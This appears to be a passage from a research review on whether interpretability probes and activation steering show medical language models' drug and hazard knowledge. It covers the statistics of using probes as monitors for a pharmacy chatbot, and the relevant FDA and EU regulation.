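| Direction at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
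| Direction at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The concept edits worked no better than edits to random concepts. Their best result came from setting the hazard concepts to zero, although one would expect raising them to help. The concepts probably had little influence to begin with, since 99.92% of their values were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Steering at layer 23 with α = 10 gave the best result, correcting 15 more hazards than it disrupted. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At α = 5, a random direction corrected 3 hazards and disrupted 9, while the chosen direction corrected 10 more than it disrupted. The choice of direction therefore probably matters, but even at the highest strength, steering left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

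### How large the gap is

The figure of 53 points comes from subtracting a sensitivity, the share of hazards detected, from an AUROC, which is a different measure. Sensitivity depends on where a method draws the line between hazardous and benign messages, so a model that labeled every message a hazard would reach 100%.

Putting both on the same scale is easy. For a plain yes/no answer, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and the share of benign cases passed:

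(0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65

The gap is then about 0.33 instead of 0.53. The probe also clearly outperformed the answers in the share of hazards detected. It classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so even if all 15 of its errors were missed hazards, it detected at least 129 of 144, or 90%.

The count of detected hazards is also too low. The instructions to the model gave "contact doctor" as an example of a recommended action, but the program's list of phrases has "call your doctor" and "contact your provider" instead. With a broader list, Basu and colleagues found that Qwen detected 72.9% of the hazards, so it had detected about half of the 79 "missed" hazards but worded its answers differently. Another 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, for which advice to call a doctor or an ambulance would be odd.

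Basu and colleagues argue that the list does not bias the steering results, because they apply the same list before and after steering. But if steering only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", that would count as a correction, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes like this.

### Predicting hazards from the source of the case

The two halves of the data are a more serious problem for the probe:

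| Source | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe could do well just by recognising who wrote the text. The paper does not calculate how well, but its counts are enough to do so. Suppose a classifier gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every patient message a score of 0. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case. The hazard wins in 132 × 188 = 24,816 of them. Another 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs are ties, which count as half, so

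AUROC = (24,816 + 5,616) / 36,864 ≈ 0.83

This classifier knows nothing about medicine. It would still label 320 of the 400 cases correctly (80%), compared with 281 (70%) for Qwen's answers.

The paper doesn't report separate scores for the probe within each source, which would be the obvious check, but the pooled AUROC limits how low those scores could be. At 0.982, only about 680 of the 36,864 pairs are in the wrong order. Even if all of these were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the AUROC within that half would be about 0.92, so the source alone can't explain the result. Among the real patient messages, which have only 12 hazards and 2,256 pairs, the AUROC could be as low as 0.70.

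The score within the physician-written half may still depend mostly on vocabulary. The probe already reached 0.964 at layer 0, the earliest layer in the results, using activations averaged over all the words of a message. Words such as "overdose" or "swelling" could be enough to produce that score. A word-count classifier on the same cases, like the one that beat the probes for grades of evidence, would show how much the later layers add. Without that comparison, Basu and colleagues' description of the knowledge as "near-perfect" is too strong.

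### What failed steering can mean

If a probe detects a hazard and steering doesn't change the answer, the model may not use that information. But steering can also fail because researchers added the wrong direction, or because the edit was too crude to change the information without damaging something else.

The steering direction is a likely problem in the hazard study. The probe separated hazards from benign cases, while the steering direction separated detected hazards from missed ones. Its cosine similarity with the benign-to-hazard direction was 0.50. The probe also used the average over all input tokens, while steering changed only the last token. The experiment therefore did not test whether Qwen uses the information the probe read.

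The modest success at α = 10 is also hard to interpret. The researchers appear to have computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, which would make the steering look more effective than it would be on new cases. They also don't report how this steering affected the 256 benign cases. A push towards urgent advice in every case could by itself produce the net gain of 15 hazards, because it would correct many missed hazards and disrupt few detections, but it would also cause more false alarms.

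The sparse autoencoder was probably too crude. Basu and colleagues trained their own because no ready-made one existed for this model. It had about 117 million weights but only 62,662 training activations, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, compared with 114 of 131,072 in the Gemma Scope autoencoder that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. With so many features active at once, each is less likely to stand for a single concept. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but many of these may have responded to the source of the text.

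Strangely, the autoencoder edits changed no answers, even with random features or doubled values. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a bug that stopped the edits from reaching the model would produce the same result. Using the same code for an edit that is known to work would help rule this out.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, included such a check by steering whether the model refused requests. The study covered medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe separated these errors from other wrong answers only moderately well (AUROC 0.672). Liu tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the three set-ups examined in detail, 38% to 56% of the answers changed, so the edits clearly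 affected the model.

When Liu instead erased the direction for these errors, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average (standard deviation 1.8). The model therefore seems to rely on something along this direction, even though steering along it corrects no errors. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers, or is part of it. Failed steering is thus weak evidence that a model ignores the information.

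The probe in this study used the activation at the end of the model's answer. A probe on the activation just before the answer began was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the signal appeared too late to help prevent the error.

A more flexible edit may work better. Liu trained a small neural network to alter the activations, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), but this was one favourable result among many tests and needs repeating. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) also tested a single average direction, on 42 yes/no questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had answered incorrectly. Adding this average difference had only a small fraction of the effect of copying in a full activation from a question the model had answered correctly. But the edit was in the last layer, where the activation almost directly determines the next word, so copying it may have done little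 more than transfer the other question's answer.

Correcting a model's errors is also a different goal from showing that it uses the information the probe reads. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge work on model internals by its actionability, because much of it has had little practical effect. This is a sensible standard for a tool meant to make medical advice safer. But an edit that made every answer worse could still show that the model uses the information, as long as random edits of the same size did much less damage.

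### Edits that changed clinical answers

Experiments on patient gender and race have had more success in changing what clinical models write. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo-7B to invent patients with a given disease. Women were 94% of the invented patients with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, well above the true shares.

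The researchers then used activation patching. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP activation for "Male" at layer 18 and copied it onto the last token of the disease's name. This did not switch the patient's gender until they doubled the size of the activation, which made every invented patient a man and hardly changed the quality of the text. An activation from "prostate", in a request about prostate cancer, worked the same way. Race was harder to change, and patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better than patching one.

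The same kind of edit affected medical judgements. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the words that showed their gender and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" activation patched in than with the "male" one. The difference was 3.6 points when the prompt stated the gender instead. For race, patching made the model answer yes 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for white patients, compared with 4.3 points when the prompt stated the race.

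This is fairly good evidence that the model uses gender in its answers. But copying the activation for "Male" is close to inserting the word itself. The edit shows that the model uses gender when it is given directly, which is easier than inferring it from the rest of a note.

A second study shows that adding information can have very different results from removing it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used two Gemma 2 models and ready-made autoencoders from Gemma Scope. They trained a probe to predict race from hospital notes and identified the feature most associated with Black patients. Strengthening this feature raised the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that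 share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations cited race as a reason.

These effects are very large, partly because the researchers chose the strength of the edit to produce many "yes" answers without spoiling the text. Removing the feature instead lowered the share of Black patients among invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%. But on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a disease from hospital notes, removing seven to nine race features changed the models' preference between "Yes" and "No" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference between Black and white patients in four of five tasks.

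Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing a few features would leave enough of the information elsewhere for the model to use. The same could happen with a drug reaction, since a model may represent ibuprofen's bleeding risk at several tokens and layers. Their results also make the null result for Qwen's autoencoder less surprising. Autoencoder features can change clinical answers, at least in Gemma 2 with better-trained autoencoders.

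### A causal test for one drug fact

Causal studies of drug knowledge in 2026 have not yet edited the link between a single drug and a single adverse reaction. Khwaja and colleagues patched only drug groups, and Mo and colleagues studied name endings and drug classes.

The tools for this test already exist. Berkowitz and colleagues trained their drug probes on the larger of the two Gemma 2 models that Ahsan and Wallace steered, and both teams used autoencoders from Gemma Scope. Researchers could therefore try to edit that model's representation of ibuprofen's bleeding risk.

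The first step is to find a direction for bleeding without using ibuprofen or other anti-inflammatory painkillers. Otherwise the direction might only mark the drug's class. The training drugs should include pairs from the same class that differ in bleeding risk, where such pairs exist. One would then erase the direction at the tokens of "ibuprofen" only, over several layers so that later ones can't easily rebuild it, and ask the model a range of questions:

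| Question after the edit | If the edit removed the bleeding risk | If it removed the drug's class | If it damaged the model generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can ibuprofen cause stomach bleeding? | Changes | Changes | May change |
| Can ibuprofen harm the kidneys? | Same | Probably changes | May change |
| Does ibuprofen relieve pain? | Same | Probably changes | May change |
| Can naproxen cause stomach bleeding? | Same | Same | May change |

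The questions about ibuprofen's other effects matter most, because many edits could make the model treat ibuprofen as an unknown word. The naproxen question is a proper test only if the prompt names both drugs, because the edit could not change the answer about naproxen in a prompt without the word "ibuprofen".

One could measure the change by how far the edit moves the model's preference from "Yes" to "No". For each question, let

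D = (z_Yes − z_No) before the edit − (z_Yes − z_No) after it

and compare D for ibuprofen and bleeding with the average D for the other questions. If the first is 5 and the average is 0.3, the edit is highly selective. Random directions of the same length, and a direction for another reaction such as kidney injury, should produce much smaller changes in the bleeding answer. The opposite edit is worth trying too. Adding the bleeding direction to the tokens of paracetamol, which is much easier on the stomach, should make the model warn about bleeding.

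A direct question may still be too close to the probe's own task. The model should also give advice that depends on the fact, for example when someone with a stomach ulcer asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Before the edit, a good model would warn against it because of the risk of bleeding. The edit would show that the model uses what the probe reads if it removed this warning for ibuprofen, kept the same warning for naproxen, and did not change what the model writes about ibuprofen's effects on pain or the kidneys. A result for one drug could still be due to chance, so it would have to hold for most of a list of drugs that were not used to find the direction.

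## Judging a probe as safety evidence in medicine

Even a successful experiment on ibuprofen would not settle whether a pharmacy chain should let a chatbot answer patients' questions about their medicines. A developer might use a probe in two ways, and a probe that works well for one can be useless for the other. The developer might offer it to the chain as evidence that the model has drug knowledge, or run it alongside the chatbot to flag doubtful answers for a pharmacist.

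### Knowledge and monitoring

To be evidence of this chatbot's knowledge, a probe would have to work on new drug classes and brand names, beat a text classifier, and detect information that affects the model's advice. Even then, the chain could learn more by testing the answers that patients see. The evidence is more useful to the developer. If the model encodes a drug's risks but leaves them out of its answers, a better prompt or some fine-tuning may be enough. If it lacks the facts, it needs a reference to look them up in.

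A monitor could rely on crude verbal clues, without showing that the model has medical knowledge, as long as it caught enough errors in practice. Such clues are likely to stop working when the questions change, though. The monitor also needs to be tested on wrong answers that the chatbot it monitors gave to real patients. Mishra and colleagues mostly used wrong options from exams, and they leave open how these compare with the errors a chatbot makes by itself. Their probes also judged an answer that was already in the prompt, so using them would require running the chatbot's finished answer through the model again.

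Some errors may leave nothing for a monitor to detect. Suppose a regulator adds a warning to a drug's label after the model's training has ended. If the model encodes the drug as safe, it will probably process "this drug is safe" much like any true statement, so the probe is unlikely to detect the error.

### Ten thousand answers

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. The probe flags 70% of the wrong answers (a sensitivity of 0.70) and 25% of the right ones (a specificity of 0.75).

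| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 2,375 | 2,725 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 7,125 | 7,275 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 350 of the 2,725 flags, or 12.8%, are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

where π is the share of answers that are wrong, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity.

This is still better than checking at random. A pharmacist who checked 2,725 randomly chosen answers would find about 136 wrong ones instead of 350. The error rate is also lower among unflagged answers, at 2.1% compared with 5% for all answers. But a patient can't tell which unflagged answers are wrong, and may trust them more because they passed a safety check. Mishra and colleagues warn of this kind of false assurance and consider an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 "not sufficient for patient-facing safety monitoring".

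The probe in this example is at the top of that range. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, its sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80. At an AUROC of 0.65, roughly what the medical exam probes scored on one new question set, a probe with the same specificity would catch only about 224 of the 500 errors.

Many probe studies make flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because half of the answers they test on are wrong. If 5,000 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, 74% of this probe's flags would be correct, but only 2.8% would be correct with a better chatbot that got 1% of answers wrong.

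The same thing happened to Qwen's own hazard warnings in the study by Basu and colleagues. Two-thirds of the physician-written cases contained a hazard, and 62 of Qwen's 84 warnings on them (74%) were right. Only 6% of the real patient messages contained a hazard, and 3 of Qwen's 21 warnings on them (14%) were right. Qwen gave false alarms on a smaller share of the benign real messages than of the benign physician-written cases, but there were many more benign real messages.

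### Cutoffs, tired reviewers and serious errors

The developer can trade missed errors against false alarms by moving the cutoff. The table shows three cutoffs for the same probe, again assuming normal distributions.

| Specificity | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags correct | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 164 | 475 | 25.7% | 336 |
| 0.75 | 350 | 2,375 | 12.8% | 150 |
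| 0.50 | 442 | 4,750 | 8.5% | 58 |

At two minutes per flag, a pharmacist would need about 91 hours to review the flags from the middle setting and about 21 hours for the strictest. The middle setting also produces nearly seven false alarms for every real one, which risks alarm fatigue, the tendency of people to stop responding when most alarms are false. If pharmacists dismissed half of the middle setting's correct flags, 325 wrong answers would reach patients instead of 150. The strictest setting would let through 336 even if pharmacists gave every flag their full attention. The two settings would then protect patients about equally well, but the strictest would take less than a quarter of the work. None of the medical probe studies described so far measured how reviewers respond to flags, so nobody knows which setting would be safer.

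These counts also give all errors equal weight. A wrong answer about whether a tablet contains lactose usually matters less than telling someone with a bleeding ulcer to take ibuprofen. Suppose 50 of the 500 wrong answers are dangerous. A probe with an overall sensitivity of 0.70 would miss 15 of them if it caught dangerous and other errors at the same rate, but 30 if it caught 20 of the dangerous answers and 330 of the other 450.

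In principle, the cutoff should depend on how much harm an error would do. If an uncaught error is n times as bad as having to check an answer, a check is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 1/n. That threshold is 1% for an error 100 times as bad as a check and 20% for one five times as bad. This rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, which the medical exam probes mostly failed to provide. It also needs a separate estimate of severity, because a probe for correctness doesn't measure how harmful an error would be. A simpler policy would be to send all answers on certain subjects, such as children's doses, to a pharmacist whatever the probe's score.

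### Access and updates

A hospital that uses a closed model would have to rely on the model's developer to build the probe and report the results honestly. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, according to the US Food and Drug Administration, many generative AI-enabled medical devices use another company's model, and the device maker may know little about the model's training data or architecture. The device maker may then be unable to run a probe either.

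Model updates are a problem even with full access, because a probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. If a new version's activation vectors have a different length, the old probe won't run, so the failure is easy to notice. If the length is the same, the probe will still produce scores, but they may be meaningless. Changes to the chatbot's instructions or to the documents it looks up also change the activations and could shift the scores.

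Retraining the probe is cheap, but testing it again is not. The new version will make different errors, so someone has to find and label them. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.70 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 323

wrong answers. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, that means checking roughly 6,500 answers after every major update.

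*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on describing future changes to an AI device in advance. A company that relied on a probe could sensibly include the probe's retraining and retesting in such a plan.

### Risks that depend on the patient

The medical results so far come mainly from exam questions and small open models. Mishra and colleagues limit their conclusions to exam-style questions in English and point out that errors in free text can be partly correct or depend on context. The right advice about a medicine often depends on the patient. Ibuprofen for a headache is reasonable for most healthy adults but risky for people who have poor kidney function or take warfarin. A probe trained on drug names alone gives the same score for all of these patients.

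*Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 22% of hospitalised older adults have an adverse drug reaction and that 60% of these cases are preventable. Most of the preventable cases involve predictable factors, such as taking several medicines or having several illnesses. The paper reviews 49 studies of language models and adverse drug events, but excludes interactions between drugs. It finds that few of these models had been tested on outside data.

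The hazard cases of Basu and colleagues include patient-specific risks, but very few of each kind. Only six involve medicines that are unsafe with kidney disease. Catching all six would be weak evidence, because a probe that catches only 61% of such cases would do so about one time in twenty. A convincing test would keep the drug the same, change the dose, kidney function or other medicines, and check whether the probe's output changes when the right answer does.

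### What regulators ask for

As of late 2026, the FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled device software is still a draft from January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages of recommendations covering a device's whole life cycle, including its user interface, risks and data. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers should describe the model's architecture openly, test the device on representative groups of people and monitor it for loss of performance after release. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to finish this guidance in its 2027 fiscal year and to draft advice on generative AI.

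In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper that proposes evaluating generative AI-enabled medical devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate doctors (FDA, 2026). Developers would first test a device on benchmarks, then confirm that it performs as intended in clinical conditions, and then monitor it after release. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no requirements, and notes that developers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own device.

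Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises that some users can't spot a wrong answer, and is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For a medicines chatbot, this change would make good monitors more valuable, whether or not they use probes.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a separate draft also from January 2025, covers AI that produces evidence for decisions on drugs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a company would have to show in seven steps that a model's output is credible for a specific "context of use". The draft could apply to a probe that ranks drugs by suspected liver injury if a company used the ranking as evidence of a drug's safety. FDA's list of documents, *Artificial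 Intelligence for Drug Development*, includes newer principles of good practice from January 2026 but only the January 2025 version of this draft.

Drug companies that offer their own chatbots face another rule. In October 2026, the FDA issued final guidance that treats information that a drug company's software gives patients about the company's medicines as a form of drug labelling, even if the software is not a medical device (Akin, *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, 2026).

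The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (quoted by Basu and colleagues). According to a July 2026 National Law Review article, an amendment that took effect that month postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which is not a regulator, published *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, a report on drug safety monitoring, in December 2025. The report compares AI systems to medicines, which need approved uses, known side effects and warnings. The transparency chapter in CIOMS's *Draft report for Public Consultation* (2025) has separate parts on disclosing the use of AI, the model, explainability and performance.

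None of the requirements described in these accounts concerns a model's internal activations. Neither the FDA's announcement of its discussion paper nor the headings of the CIOMS draft's transparency chapter mention activations. A developer could still submit probe results, but they would not replace evidence of how well the device performs.

### Testing the answers directly

Testing a model's answers works on closed models and measures what users see. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether a drug had caused a patient's reaction. They used 55 reports to the FDA from 2024, containing 337 drug–reaction pairs. Three experts rated each pair on a standard World Health Organization scale, mainly as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", and the majority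 decided the final rating.

The models were two versions of GPT-5.4 and two of Gemini 2.5. Each received a patient's details, the patient's medicines with their start and end dates, and what happened after the patient stopped or restarted a drug. This information is much closer to patient-specific risk than a drug's name alone.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, matching the experts on 80.4% of its judgements. Since the experts rated 60.8% of the pairs "unlikely", a model that always gave that answer would score 60.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

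κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.495. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.762 on a related measure for several raters. The researchers picked the best of six prompting methods for each model after seeing the results, so the models' scores may be slightly too high.

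The models did worst on "possible", where expert judgement matters most. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that rating in only 28% of the cases where the experts did, and rated 41% of those cases "unlikely". Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort reports and having experts carefully review those that a model rates "possible". But if experts reviewed only those reports, they would miss 72% of the cases they would rate "possible" themselves. To catch more of them, experts would also have to check many of the reports that the model rates "probable" or "unlikely".

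A direct test like this can show where a model fails, but it doesn't flag errors in new answers, which a probe could in principle do.

### Checking answers against drug references

Another way to catch errors is to compare answers with a trusted reference. In *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built DrugGPT, a system that consults references before it answers. One language model identifies the information needed to answer a question. A second finds it in PubMed (a database of medical research), on Drugs.com or on the UK National Health Service website, and a third writes the answer and shows its sources. The table gives accuracy in percent.

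| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | DrugGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying adverse effects in case reports | 60.2 | 66.4 | 83.7 |
| Effects of alcohol and pregnancy on a drug's safety | 46.5 | 52.0 | 91.8 |
| Whether two drugs interact | 62.8 | 68.1 | 97.1 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 are old models, and current ones would probably narrow the gap. The tests may also favour DrugGPT if some of their answer keys come from the references it consults. Benefiting from those references is partly the point of looking things up, but the scores would then apply only to questions the references cover. A reference can be out of date, the system can find the wrong passage, and a general page on ibuprofen may not be enough to decide what a particular patient should do.

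Still, reference checking lets a pharmacist read the source and see what is wrong, whereas a probe gives only a score. The chain could also add a newly discovered side effect to its reference the same day, without retraining the model or a probe.

A probe is most useful when added to other checks. Suppose a reference check catches 400 of the 500 wrong answers. If the probe catches 70% of the remaining 100, only 30 are left. But the reference check and the probe may fail on the same questions, such as those about new or obscure drugs. If the probe catches only 20 of the 100, 80 wrong answers are left, and the chain still has to deal with more than 2,000 false alarms. The probe's added value therefore depends on how well it detects errors that the reference check misses, which can't be calculated from its overall AUROC.

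The chain could instead use the probe to choose which answers to check. If reference checks still caught 80% of the errors in the answers they covered, checking only the 2,725 flagged answers would catch 280 errors, compared with 400 from checking all 10,000. Checking only flagged answers is a poor choice when checks are automatic and cheap, but it makes more sense when each one takes a pharmacist's time.

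Basu and colleagues also see a role for probes as independent monitors that request human review. Their attempts to make the model correct itself mostly failed, so monitoring is the more realistic use. A probe should still have to outperform simpler monitors, such as the model's own probability of being correct or a text classifier, which did about as well as a probe at flagging weakly supported medical claims.

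### The "false hope" objection

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current ways of explaining medical AI offer "false hope". As Basu and colleagues summarise it, explanations derived from a model after the fact do not reliably show when the model is wrong. A doctor might trust a bad answer more because it comes with a convincing explanation.

This objection is hard to answer when a developer uses a probe as evidence of a model's knowledge. A chart showing that the model separates harmful from harmless drugs is reassuring, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. Such charts could do harm if they made a hospital less careful about testing answers.

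A monitor is less vulnerable because people can check its predictions. They can count how many of the model's errors it catches and how many it misses, for example 350 caught and 150 missed. But this reply gives up much of what makes probes attractive, because it treats the monitor as just another classifier. The fact that it reads the model's activations is then no reason to trust it more, unless doing so catches more errors.

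Another response, which Basu and colleagues attribute to Rudin, is to use models whose workings people can understand from the start. Basu and colleagues tested one such model, Steerling-8B, which is built around named medical concepts. It detected only 51 of the 144 hazards, fewer than Qwen's 65. One model's result doesn't refute Rudin, but named concepts alone didn't make this model safe.

Defenders of interpretability can also argue that it helps developers find faults before release. For example, developers could learn from the race features that Ahsan and Wallace found, even if no doctor ever saw them. But developers could also have found the bias by comparing the model's answers about otherwise identical patients of different races.

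Basu and colleagues conclude that regulators should require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming they do. A fair trial for the medicines chatbot would give some pharmacists the answers the probe flagged and others an equal number of randomly chosen answers, then compare how many serious errors each group caught.

### A checklist for reading a probe claim

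| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Is the claim about knowledge, model use or monitoring? | The study measures one and claims another |
| Who chose the labels, and how? | Many negatives only mean that nobody found evidence of harm |
| How many independent cases are there? | Hundreds of prompts cover a few drugs or classes |
| What was missing from the training set? | The test drugs share classes, name endings or sources with the training drugs |
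| What did the probe have to beat? | There is no text classifier or probability from the model itself |
| When did researchers choose the layer and cutoff? | They used the test cases to choose them |
| If they claim that the model uses the information, what did they change? | There are no random edits for comparison, or unrelated answers changed too |
| Where did the wrong answers come from? | They are exam options or planted errors, not the chatbot's own mistakes |
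| How common are errors in the test and in practice? | Half the test cases are wrong, but few real answers are |
| Which errors did the probe miss? | There are no separate results for dangerous errors, doses, kidney disease or drug combinations |
| Does the result apply to the model now in use? | The model, its instructions or its references have changed since the test |
| What happens after a flag? | Nobody has measured whether reviewers catch more serious errors with the probe than without it |
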